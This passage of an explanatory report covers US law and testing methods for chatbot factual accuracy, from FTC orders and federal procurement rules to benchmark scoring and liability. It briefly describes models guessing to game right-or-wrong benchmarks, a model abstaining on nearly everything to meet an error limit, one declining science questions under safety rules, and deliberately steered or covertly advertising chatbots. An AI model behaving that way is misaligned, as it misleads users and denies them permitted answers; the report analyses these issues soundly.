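| DoNotPay | $193,000 | Final FTC order, due to last until at least January 2045 |
| Pieces Technologies | None | Texas settlement, with duties due to last until 2029 |
| Rytr | None | FTC order set aside in December 2025 |

The FTC's orders against Workado and DoNotPay were already final in January 2026, although its website still labelled both cases "Pending". If either company breaks its order, it can face civil penalties, which the FTC generally can't impose for a first breach of Section 5.

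Pieces said that Texas could cancel the settlement after one year at the company's request. Rangel (2024), in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, expected the duties to continue through 2029, with periodic checks by the state. Smarter Technologies bought Pieces in September 2025 and used its technology in a new product for writing clinical notes, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas’ Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches ‘SmarterNotes’ Clinical AI Solution*.

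### What to keep on file before publishing a figure

No US rule lists the evidence that every AI company needs to support an accuracy claim. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standards are still developing but will probably require information about a model's training and testing. The Workado order is the most detailed public guide, although it binds only Workado. A company could use the order and the Pieces settlement to assemble the following file of evidence.

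| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Definition | What counts as correct, wrong or declined; the unit; any severity scale and who applies it |
| Test set | The questions and their sources; why they resemble real use; how the company kept them out of the training data |
| Sampling | How the company chose the questions, how many it used and the share of each type |
| Results | The answers, how people or software graded them, and a breakdown by type of error |
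| Date and version | When the test took place; the exact model, instructions, settings and search tools |
| Known limits | Languages, subjects or uses with worse results; relevant customer complaints |

The file should include unfavourable evidence. For five years after it last makes a claim, Workado must keep any tests and complaints that call the claim into question. A company that keeps only the best of ten tests would struggle to explain the other nine if the FTC asked about them.

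A deployer should test its finished product, because the instructions, documents and search tools it adds can change the underlying model's accuracy. It should also ask the provider to announce model updates. If the model changes, the deployer needs to repeat the test, withdraw its accuracy figure or state clearly that the figure applies to an earlier version.

The file affects the wording of an advertisement. The recruitment tool from the EU example answered 900 of 1,000 questions, 855 of them correctly. Advertising it as "95% accurate" would be risky, because many employers would assume the figure covered all the questions. A safer version would be, "In our October 2026 test of version 3.2, the tool answered 900 of 1,000 questions about English-language CVs, and 95% of those answers were correct." If the tool did much worse on CVs in other languages, the company should say so next to the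 figure.

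## What US governments may demand of a model's answers

No US government requires chatbots in general to give true answers, but the federal government demands something close to that from the models it buys. A December 2025 rule requires new federal contracts for language models to include a "truth-seeking" principle. Agencies check compliance mostly by reading vendors' documents, and the requirement doesn't apply when a company sells the same model to the public.

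A law for the public market would face a constitutional obstacle. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, also protects many false statements.

### The truth-seeking principle

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which restricts agencies to language models that follow two principles. Under truth-seeking, a model "shall be truthful" when users ask for facts or analysis, and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under ideological neutrality, developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

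The order's examples concern deliberate design choices, such as an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. But its wording on truthfulness is broad enough to cover a court case that a model made up, and its sentence about uncertainty comes close to requiring models not to answer when they are unsure.

Read alone, truth-seeking is a duty of result. The instructions for applying it turn it into something much milder. They come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, in OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). An agency must request four things from every vendor:

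- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores;
- guidance for users, such as tutorials;
- a way for users to report output that violates the principles.

None of these has to include a hallucination rate, and OMB sets no minimum score. An agency that wants more assurance can ask what the developer did to improve factuality, how the model handles incomplete information, and how it scored on tests of honesty or accuracy. It can also ask about changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. A provider that adjusted its model for a Chinese filing or a Colorado law might have to disclose the change to a US agency.

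Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a procedure for reporting violations. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract, and under the executive order the vendor must then pay to remove the model. A single false answer is unlikely to end a contract, because the vendor first gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. A citizen misinformed by a government chatbot can't sue under the order, because it creates no rights for anyone outside the government.

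Critics writing in Lawfare, a legal publication, object that vendors evaluate themselves and that existing contracts are exempt. The first criticism is fair, but the second is a little too strong, because OMB tells agencies to add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. OMB's instructions expire in December 2027 unless it renews them.

### What vendors now promise

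The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, had trouble turning the principle into a contract clause. Its March 2026 draft called for "commercial efforts" from vendors, while its June draft required them to ensure compliance (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). Vendors objected that they could not guarantee the neutrality of models they don't build (Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, 2026).

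The final GSA clause requires "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model to answer factually, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). China's regulator made much the same change in 2023, when it replaced "true and accurate" with "effective measures". The GSA clause may still contain one absolute duty, because after the words about reasonable efforts it adds a second "must" before "acknowledge uncertainty". A strict contracting officer could argue that the vendor breaches the clause whenever its model states a doubtful fact with confidence, however hard the vendor tried to prevent it.

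The clause also gives the government powers that OMB's document requests do not. An agency may run automated tests of a model's truthfulness and suspend its use at any time. The vendor must report any material change that makes the output less truthful within seven days. If the government terminates the contract for cause, the vendor is liable for removal costs up to 25% of the affected order. The clause doesn't specify which test the agency should use or what score a model needs, so a vendor should try to settle both before signing.

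The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a temporary departure from GSA's regulations, and a formal rulemaking will follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The clause covers chatbots, AI agents and similar products that process government data, but not tools that a contractor uses only internally.

Other departments have their own versions. The Department of Energy (2026) sent instructions to its contracting staff in May. On 20 October, the Pentagon issued templates that its branches can adapt to the risk of each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A vendor's obligations under the same principle may therefore differ by department.

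### The argument that state laws make models less truthful

On 11 December 2025, the day OMB issued its instructions, Trump signed a second order, Executive Order 14365, against state AI laws. It claimed that some of these laws, such as Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, force companies to alter truthful output.

Suppose a lender's model predicts that 8% of borrowers in one district will default, against 4% in another, and most people in the first district belong to an ethnic minority. If state law makes the developer liable for discriminatory results, the developer might adjust the predictions to narrow the gap. In the administration's view, the adjusted predictions are less truthful, and the developer deceives any lender that expects the model's best prediction.

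The FTC adopted this reasoning in a proposed policy statement on 1 July 2026. Its announcement warned that companies may deceive consumers if they distort output to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives. It added that federal law overrides, or pre-empts, a state law like Colorado's to the extent that the two conflict. Rozen and Godoy (2026) reported in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory answers could itself lead to a violation.

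The FTC's proposed policy statement largely leaves hallucination aside, although its title refers to the "suppression of accuracy". Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC distinguishes deliberate steering from errors caused by technological limits, which generally don't raise the same concern. Steptoe's *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws* (2026) interprets the statement the same way. The policy would therefore have little bearing on a chatbot that invents a campus, but it might apply to one whose developer had deliberately made it more cautious about ethnic stereotypes.

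The argument depends on treating the unadjusted output as the true one. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) objects that this misunderstands both how companies build models and what "accurate" means. Developers always choose a model's data and training goals, so there is no untouched version to compare with. If a recruitment model learned from managers who had overlooked good female applicants, changing its scores could make it better at predicting who would do the job well. In the lending example, though, the adjustment might make the predictions worse. Whether an adjustment reduces accuracy therefore depends on the model and can't be settled for a whole category of laws.

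The claim about pre-emption has another weakness. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) notes that companies can avoid deception by repeatedly and conspicuously disclosing that their systems prioritise certain objectives. A developer could therefore adjust its scores as the state requires and tell customers it has done so. Courts usually find a conflict only if a company can't obey both laws or the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose. A state law that allows such disclosure seems to meet neither condition.

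In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) agrees with the proposal that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know when a system pursues objectives they wouldn't expect, but he thinks other parts of the proposal depart from the FTC's established approach. This middle position is persuasive, because a chatbot that secretly favoured its owner's political party would mislead its users whether or not Colorado had passed a law.

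### Pre-emption in December 2026

State AI laws remained valid in early December 2026 because no federal statute had overridden them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the main attempts to override them were an executive order, a White House framework for legislation and the FTC's statement, which was still a proposal on 29 November. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC can override state law alone.

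The December order also created a Justice Department task force to sue states, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's law. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a law that mainly requires notices to the people affected. The dispute continued, as the FTC's criticism came seven weeks later and, according to Inside Privacy, concerned the new law. Colorado's attorney general has since proposed detailed rules covering important decisions and chatbots, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

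Congress could settle the matter by statute. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers regarding risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would keep rules for deployers and state laws that apply to businesses generally.

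The bill would therefore probably not affect a state ban on chatbots that pose as doctors. A state law requiring developers to publish hallucination rates would be more vulnerable, since it might count as risk transparency. But in November Trahan proposed letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January and expects state laws to keep differing. Until a court or Congress intervenes, a provider that ignores a state law because of the executive order risks liability under that law.

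### State laws closest to an accuracy duty

Several states already limit what chatbots may claim to be. Those limits are easier to enforce than a requirement that chatbots give true answers. The New York proposals below would go further.

| Measure | Status | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Utah Artificial Intelligence Policy Act | In force since May 2024 | A company can't avoid consumer protection law by arguing that its AI made the statement |
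| Nevada AB 406 | In force since July 2025 | Providers may not claim that their AI can give professional mental health care |
| Illinois Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act | In force since August 2025 | AI may not provide therapy |
| California AB 489 | In force since January 2026 | AI products may not imply that a licensed health professional is giving the advice |
| New York S 5668 | Bill introduced in 2025 | Liability for misleading or incorrect chatbot information that causes harm |
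| New York S 7263 | Bill introduced in 2025 | Liability for advice that only a licensed professional may give |

A chatbot that calls itself "Dr Lee" could put its provider in breach of the California law even if its medical advice is excellent. A chatbot that makes clear it is an AI doesn't break this rule, even if it then recommends ten times the safe dose. An official can enforce the ban by reading the product's wording, without deciding any medical question.

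Utah's law comes closer to regulating the answers themselves. If an airline's chatbot misstates the refund policy, as Air Canada's did, the airline can't defend itself in Utah by blaming the software. But the state must show that the statement broke an existing consumer protection law, so giving the wrong date for a battle wouldn't be a violation.

Of the two New York bills, only S 5668 would make incorrectness itself a basis for liability. It would work much like a duty of result, but only where the error caused financial loss or other demonstrable harm. S 7263 would apply to advice that a person would need a licence to give, so it could cover correct legal advice but would not cover a false answer about history.

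### When the Constitution protects a false statement

The government can prefer accurate models when it buys them, much as it can prefer reliable cars, but it has far less freedom to regulate what companies say to the public. The order on truth-seeking reflects this difference. It applies only to government purchases and expresses reluctance to regulate models in the private market.

The leading case on false speech is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), which concerned a man who falsely claimed at a public meeting to have won the Medal of Honor. The Supreme Court struck down the law that made his lie a crime. Four of the six justices in the majority wrote that falsity alone doesn't remove constitutional protection. The other two would have allowed a narrower law. Governments may still punish defamation, fraud, perjury and misleading advertising, where the falsehood causes or threatens a particular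 kind of harm.

If a chatbot's answers count as speech, the First Amendment would probably protect the invented campus from the earlier hypothetical. It might not protect the invented fraud conviction, because defamation law can apply there. The wrong medicine dose is the hardest to classify, because it could seriously injure a child, but the Supreme Court has been wary of letting states restrict advice merely by calling it treatment. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Court sided with a counsellor who challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy as applied to her conversations with clients. A rule against wrong doses would be easier to defend, because Colorado's ban targeted a viewpoint.

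Courts have applied the same principles to falsehoods that people create with AI. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge ruled in 2025 that a California law against deceptive AI-generated election content violated the First Amendment. The case differs from a chatbot's hallucination because the challenger chose to make a parody video, while nobody decides to make a hallucinated statement.

### Whether a model's output is speech

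The Supreme Court has not decided whether a chatbot's answers are speech. A federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they are in a May 2025 ruling at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's death. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, argued in its comments on the FTC proposal that only some uses of AI models are protected speech or editorial activity. A company that trains its chatbot to give feminist or conservative answers makes something like an editorial choice. The Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to display in much the same way in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). But a company doesn't choose its chatbot's factual errors, such as describing a university campus that doesn't exist, and it may even have warned users not to rely on such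 answers.

This makes a rule against deliberate steering harder to defend than one against hallucination. The more clearly a developer builds a viewpoint into its model, the more the output resembles the developer's own opinion. The FTC's proposal therefore targets the output with the strongest claim to protection. Free Press (2026), an advocacy group, accepts that the FTC may police product claims it can verify, but distinguishes this from judging whether ideological speech is true.

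The First Amendment may still give hallucinations some protection because it also covers people's right to receive information. If a heavy fine for every error led providers to block all questions about medicine or elections, users would lose many true answers along with the false ones.

### Requiring a disclosure

A state has more power to require a statement than to ban false ones. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), it can make a business include purely factual and uncontroversial information in its advertising if this reasonably helps prevent deception and doesn't burden the business too much. The Supreme Court showed the limits of this power in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), when it sided with pregnancy centres that challenged notices California required them to display.

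A short notice that a chatbot can make mistakes should be fairly safe under this test, because few people would dispute it. New York's S 934, a bill introduced in 2025, would require such a notice.

Requiring providers to publish a hallucination rate would give users more information, but the requirement would also be easier to challenge. A provider could argue that the chosen test misrepresents its product, for instance by penalising a model for declining to answer. The state would have a better defence if it let companies explain their method, as Texas did in its settlement with Pieces. A duty to label particular answers "ideologically biased" would be much harder to defend, because the label is a contested opinion.

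### The case for and against a general accuracy law

Supporters of a general law can point to false answers that current rules don't cover, which may mislead millions of people without giving anyone grounds to sue. Such a law could require providers to measure errors in realistic tests and take reasonable steps to reduce them, without judging each answer. That would regulate how companies build a product more than what anyone may say, and a chatbot has no opinions of its own for the Constitution to protect.

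Opponents reply that someone would still have to decide which answers are errors. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), those two groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argue that accuracy has a clear meaning for a medical classifier but not for a general language model. Whether a scan shows a tumour has a right answer that the classifier can be checked against, but there is no such answer to whether a tax cut worked. In Noble and Tsukayama (2026), *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, EFF warns against making the government the arbiter of truth.

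This worry has a basis in the executive order, which calls for truthful models but lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that distort AI output. Another administration could just as easily treat omitting those concepts as the distortion. Under a general accuracy law, either administration could impose its view on every chatbot in the country, not only those the government buys.

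This objection is strong against a law that punishes false answers on any subject, and such a law would probably also fail under *Alvarez*. It is much weaker against a duty to test for and reduce errors in drug doses, court citations or voting dates, because people of any political view can check those answers against the same source.

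## Measuring factual accuracy for a legal test

Two testers can rank the same models differently from the same answers if they use different scoring rules. An accuracy figure therefore means little until the regulator or company has fixed the questions, the source of truth, how to score questions the model declines to answer, and whether the model can search the web.

Current law leaves most of these choices open. China's standard has detailed sampling rules, but they mainly concern the risks it lists rather than factual errors. The AI Act lets providers choose their own metrics.

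### How the scoring rule changes the winner

Suppose two models take the same test of 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 30 wrong. Model B answers 60, gets 5 wrong and abstains on the other 40.

| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right answers ÷ all questions | 70% | 55% |
| Errors per question | Wrong answers ÷ all questions | 30% | 5% |
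| Errors per answer | Wrong answers ÷ questions answered | 30% | 8.3% |
| Hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis defines it | Wrong answers ÷ questions not answered correctly | 100% | 11% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | Right answers − wrong answers | 40 | 50 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | Right answers − 3 × wrong answers | −20 | 40 |

Accuracy is the only measure on which Model A does best. With a penalty of 3 per wrong answer, it scores below 0, the score a program would get by abstaining on every question.

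Model A has 15 more right answers than model B but 25 more wrong ones, so model B ranks higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 0.6 (15 divided by 25). Someone writing a pub quiz might accept 25 more wrong answers in return for 15 more right ones, but a hospital pharmacist probably wouldn't.

The penalty also determines how sure a model should be before it answers. If a model has a probability p of being right and each error costs L points, answering earns p − L(1 − p) points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Answering is therefore worthwhile only if

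p > L/(1 + L)

With no penalty for wrong answers, any guess is worth making. With a penalty of 1, answering is worthwhile only above 50% confidence; with a penalty of 3, above 75%; and with a penalty of 9, above 90%. A regulator that chooses a penalty is therefore making a policy decision about how much harm a wrong answer does. That harm varies with the subject. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift.

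A model could meet a limit on errors by declining to answer most questions. If it answered one simple question correctly and declined the other 99, it would have no errors by any of these measures. A legal test that limits errors should also set a minimum share of questions that the model must answer, or at least require the provider to publish the share that the model answers.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

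Kalai and three co-authors at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argued in September 2025 that most AI tests encourage hallucination. These tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore has a higher expected score than answering "I don't know". Developers use such tests to compare and select models, and teaching a model to abstain may lower its score.

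"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Nine gave no credit for declining to answer. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest that an unhelpful "I don't know" could get 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could get 5 or 6.

In the 2026 version of the research, Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models much like A and B on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini had the higher accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

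They then told both models to make their best guess, because only right answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Its lower score on the ordinary test had come from abstaining rather than from a lack of knowledge.

They propose stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. They tested this with four leading models and the answer-twice method described earlier. On the ordinary test, the method cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the method raised GPT-5's score from 18 to 30 points out of 100. It helped all four models at every penalty tested. Stating the penalty was evidently not enough on its own to stop the models from guessing, since without the method all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

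The 2026 version of the scoring rule is the better one to copy, because the 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, while its formula, t/(1 − t), gives 3.

The experiment shows that ordinary accuracy scores discourage a method that reduces hallucination, but not how many of today's hallucinations exist because developers pursued those scores. Open rubrics also have a practical weakness as a legal test because users rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be. A product that abstains only when the question mentions a penalty will do better on the test than in ordinary use. A regulator could avoid this by telling the provider the penalty in advance and testing the product with its normal instructions.

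### Four choices to fix before the test

The choice of questions can affect a measured error rate more than the choice of model. Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on his own biography and found that several, including the GPT-5 family, made no errors. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 answered about 44% of the questions incorrectly. A company could cite the biography test to advertise a hallucination rate of zero for a product that a critic could call useless by citing SimpleQA. A legal test should draw its questions from what the product's users ask and include some unanswerable ones, such as the birthday of a person who has never published it, where the only right response is to abstain.

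Some of the questions should also stay secret, or developers may train on them. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' results on the public and private questions in its AA-Omniscience benchmark. The models scored an average of 0.2 points lower on the public questions, so there is little sign so far that leaked questions have inflated the scores.

The tester must also decide what to check the answers against. This can be a reference answer written in advance for a short factual question, or the source document for a summary. The two checks measure different abilities. According to *AI model hallucination rates 2026*, a blog post by the software company CodingFleet, Claude Opus 4.7 had a fairly high hallucination rate of 12.0% on Vectara's benchmark, which checks summaries against their sources. Yet it came second on the AA-Omniscience index, which tests recall. A hospital buying software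 to summarise patient notes should care more about the kind of test Vectara runs.

A test of professional work can combine several sources of truth. Artificial Analysis and the company Harvey run a legal benchmark in which models complete 120 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Graders apply a list of criteria and compare the work with the task's documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion. This is close to how a client would judge it, because one invented precedent can ruin an otherwise excellent brief.

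Many tests use another language model to grade the answers, and it makes mistakes too. Kalai and colleagues note that these graders sometimes mark long but incorrect answers as correct, even in mathematics. Monperrus found that leading models could identify known hallucinations with a score of 0.93, where 1 means catching every hallucination with no false alarms. That is accurate enough to compare models whose error rates differ widely, but not to prove that a rate is extremely low. People should therefore check a random sample of the grades.

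A model's ranking can depend heavily on how a test scores questions the model declines to answer. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by the company Vals AI in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the questions that Claude Fable 5 declined. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, this combination got 93.18% right and came second. When Vals AI counted the refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and the model dropped to 94th place, near the bottom of the ranking.

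Fable 5 declined those questions because of its safety rules, not because of uncertainty about the answers. A tester should record safety refusals separately from admissions of ignorance, since only the latter help measure how well a model identifies questions it can't answer correctly. The tester should also record which model produced each answer, because the 93.18% figure is a fair description of the service if customers get the same combination of models, but not of Fable 5 alone. Testers also need a rule for hedged answers, since "It was probably 1987, but check" could count as an answer, a partial answer or an abstention.

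The last choice is whether to let the model search the web. Search roughly halved the hallucination rate of the best configuration in the HalluHard test, so a figure measured with search is a poor guide to how the same model performs without it. The tester should give the model the tools that customers get. If the product searches for only some questions, the test should let it do the same rather than force a search every time. The tester should also block web pages that contain the test's answers.

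Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. OpenAI's researchers point out that when a search finds nothing reliable, a right-or-wrong test still gives guessing a better expected score than abstaining. Search also may not help with errors that aren't caused by missing facts, such as miscounting the letters in a word.

### Factuality benchmarks in 2026

A different model leads each of the three main rankings of AA-Omniscience v1.1, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, and Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

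Fable 5.1 has a published accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it gets about 22% of the questions wrong. Carbon has a published net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. If the penalty for each wrong answer were 3 instead of 1, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but Carbon looks far safer for uses in which errors have serious consequences.

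Argon's hallucination rate of 4% is lower than Carbon's. But its net score is not among the top three, so it can't have answered more than about half the questions correctly. In an earlier 2026 ranking from Artificial Analysis, the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A rate that low means it at least partly abstained on almost every question it couldn't answer correctly. A law that set a maximum hallucination rate under this definition might therefore approve a model that answers very few questions correctly.

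The best net scores have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the benchmark in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above 0. In an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 33. Carbon reached 54 on version 1.1, even though that version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. A legal threshold based on the best models of November 2025 would therefore already be very lenient. Because of the version change, scores from before October 2026 are not directly comparable with later ones.

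Regulators should be careful with calibration error, another common measure, which shows how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. But a model that gave only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, would also have a perfect calibration score. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject calibration error as a measure of hallucination. Many users would ignore the low confidence and believe the answers.

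They suggest that a better check is to run the same test with several stated penalties for wrong answers. A model whose confidence matches its accuracy should abstain more often as the penalty rises, and a larger share of its remaining answers should be correct.

### How many answers a claim needs

Suppose a company claims that fewer than 1% of its chatbot's answers are wrong. If the true error rate were exactly 1%, the chance of finding no errors in n independent answers would be 0.99ⁿ, which is about 4.9% for 300 answers. Finding no errors in 300 answers therefore supports the claim at the usual 95% confidence level.

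More generally, the number of error-free answers needed is about 3 divided by the claimed error rate. If the tester finds one error, the sample has to be more than 50% larger.

| Claimed error rate | Answers needed with no errors | Answers needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | About 60 | About 95 |
| Below 1% | About 300 | About 475 |
| Below 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,750 |
| Below 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | About 300,000 | About 475,000 |

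The last row corresponds to the rate that Pieces advertised in Texas. A test of 300,000 answers would be about 70 times as large as SimpleQA. At two minutes per answer, a reviewer would need 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, to check them all. A small company that advertises such a rate has probably estimated it some other way, and customers have reason to ask how.

Small samples also make comparisons unreliable. Model B got 5 of its 60 answers wrong, or 8.3%, but its true error rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 18%. A regulator that set a limit of 10% could not tell from this test whether model B complied.

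The calculation works only if the sample is random and the answers are independent. Asking one question in 300 wordings mostly tests whether the model knows one fact. The calculation also assumes that the graders notice every error. If they miss half of them, 300 answers with no detected errors support only a claim that the error rate is below 2%.

A company can make a false accuracy claim look true by repeating the test. A chatbot with an error rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-answer test without an error. If the company runs ten such tests, the chance of at least one error-free result is about 40%. A regulator should therefore require the company to register the test beforehand and report every run.

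### Is accuracy the right target?

A sound accuracy test can still miss some ways an answer misleads people. Wachter and colleagues want to make providers legally responsible for aligning their models with truth, which they think involves much more than a good test score. An answer can count as careless speech even when every sentence is correct, for instance if it leaves out vital context or hides how uncertain the evidence is.

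A particular concern is that language models are more likely to repeat claims that appear often in their training data, whether or not those claims are true, so majority views can crowd out others. People then publish the models' answers, and later models train on them.

This duty would be hard to test. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that observers can justifiably disagree about whether an answer is careless speech. A duty of result would therefore be unfair, because providers couldn't know in advance which answers would break the law. A duty of conduct would be more workable. It could require providers to use a range of sources, show uncertainty and check that citations support the claims.

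Li and colleagues criticise regulators who treat accuracy as the main remedy for hallucination, arguing that this rewards superficially correct answers. For example, a made-up reference may combine a real scholar, a real journal and a plausible title. A test that checked each part separately would miss that the article doesn't exist. This is a good argument against crude tests, but HalluHard's citation checks already deal with the problem.

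Their example of advertising is harder to answer. A ChatGPT user reported that during a conversation about sushi, the chatbot recommended a nutrition programme and supplied a working link. An OpenAI engineer called it a hallucination and said that the company didn't run advertisements. If it had been a hidden advertisement, every detail in it could have been accurate. That kind of manipulation needs separate rules, such as a duty to label advertising, because an accuracy rule can't catch it.

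A numerical example illustrates the warning by Li and colleagues about misplaced trust in more accurate models. Suppose a model gets 10% of its answers wrong, and users check half of the answers and catch every error in those they check. They will believe 5 false answers in every 100. If a better model gets only 2% wrong, they will believe at most 2 in 100, even if they stop checking altogether. But if the better model still gets 6% wrong and they stop checking, they will believe 6. A more accurate model can therefore leave users believing more false answers, but only if they reduce their checking enough to outweigh the drop in errors.

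Regulators could measure this directly by giving people answers with known errors, letting them use the product as they normally would, and counting how many errors they catch. The results would also show whether warnings and source links help. This test would cost more than a benchmark, but it would come closer to measuring the harm that an accuracy rule is supposed to prevent.

The loss of plurality is harder to measure. Li and colleagues cite research in which the same GPT model answered with a more collective outlook in Chinese and a more individual one in English. They also cite a study that found Microsoft's Copilot relied heavily on British and American sources. If a benchmark accepts only one answer to a question on which cultures differ, a developer has a reason to train the other answers out of the model.

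Neither group of researchers opposes accuracy. Li and colleagues' criticism applies more to a rule based on a single score than to the duty Wachter and colleagues propose, which already covers missing viewpoints and hidden uncertainty. Li and colleagues go too far when they claim that higher accuracy makes answers only more plausible, not better grounded in truth. A model that gives the right dose of a medicine more often is more useful to patients, whichever theory of truth is correct.

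### Who decides contested facts

Existing rules differ on who sets the reference answers for an accuracy test. China's standard refers assessors to "mainstream perception". A US agency can choose its own test of truthfulness for the models it buys. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system generally chooses the test first, and an authority may later disagree with that choice.

Wachter and colleagues believe that no single public or private body should be the sole arbiter of truth, and call for open, democratic processes instead. Li and colleagues add that the sources available to a tester are not neutral, because they depend on which websites search engines index, which publishers have agreements with AI companies, and which languages have plenty of written text. A company could therefore produce biased reference answers without intending to.

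A tester can avoid much of the difficulty by separating questions according to the kind of answer they allow. A question about the year in which two countries signed a treaty has one right answer. A question about how many people died in a war may have several serious estimates, so a good answer would give the range and say where it comes from. An accuracy score should not include questions about whether the war was justified.

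A panel of people from different institutions and with different political views could write the questions for a legal test. It could remove any question whose answer its members can't agree on, and publish its sources after the test. Providers and the public could then challenge a reference answer. Each answer should have an expiry date, because the right answer to a question about the current prime minister, for example, can change suddenly.

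This procedure will remove some questions on which people badly need good information, such as how a new disease spreads while experts still disagree. The panel could keep these in a separate part of the test and judge whether the model's answers describe the disagreement fairly and sound no more certain than the experts. Those grades would depend more on opinion, so they would be a weak basis for a fine.

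Removing disputed questions also doesn't catch mistakes that the whole panel shares. If every member believes the same outdated medical advice, a model that gives newer, better advice will lose points until someone successfully challenges the reference answer.

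## Deciding who pays when a false answer causes harm

The person harmed usually bears the loss. In the best-known rulings on false AI answers, no court awarded damages. Courts in Hangzhou and Georgia dismissed the claims, a court in Nanjing ordered a written apology, and a court in Munich ordered Google to stop repeating false statements about two publishers.

Courts in all three jurisdictions must decide much the same questions: whether the answer is legally the provider's own statement, whether the claimant must prove that the provider was careless, whether a warning protected the provider, and whether the answer caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. A claimant who wants money generally has to succeed on every point. A claimant who wants an order to stop a statement can succeed by proving less, and in Germany doesn't have to prove carelessness.

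### The campus case in Hangzhou

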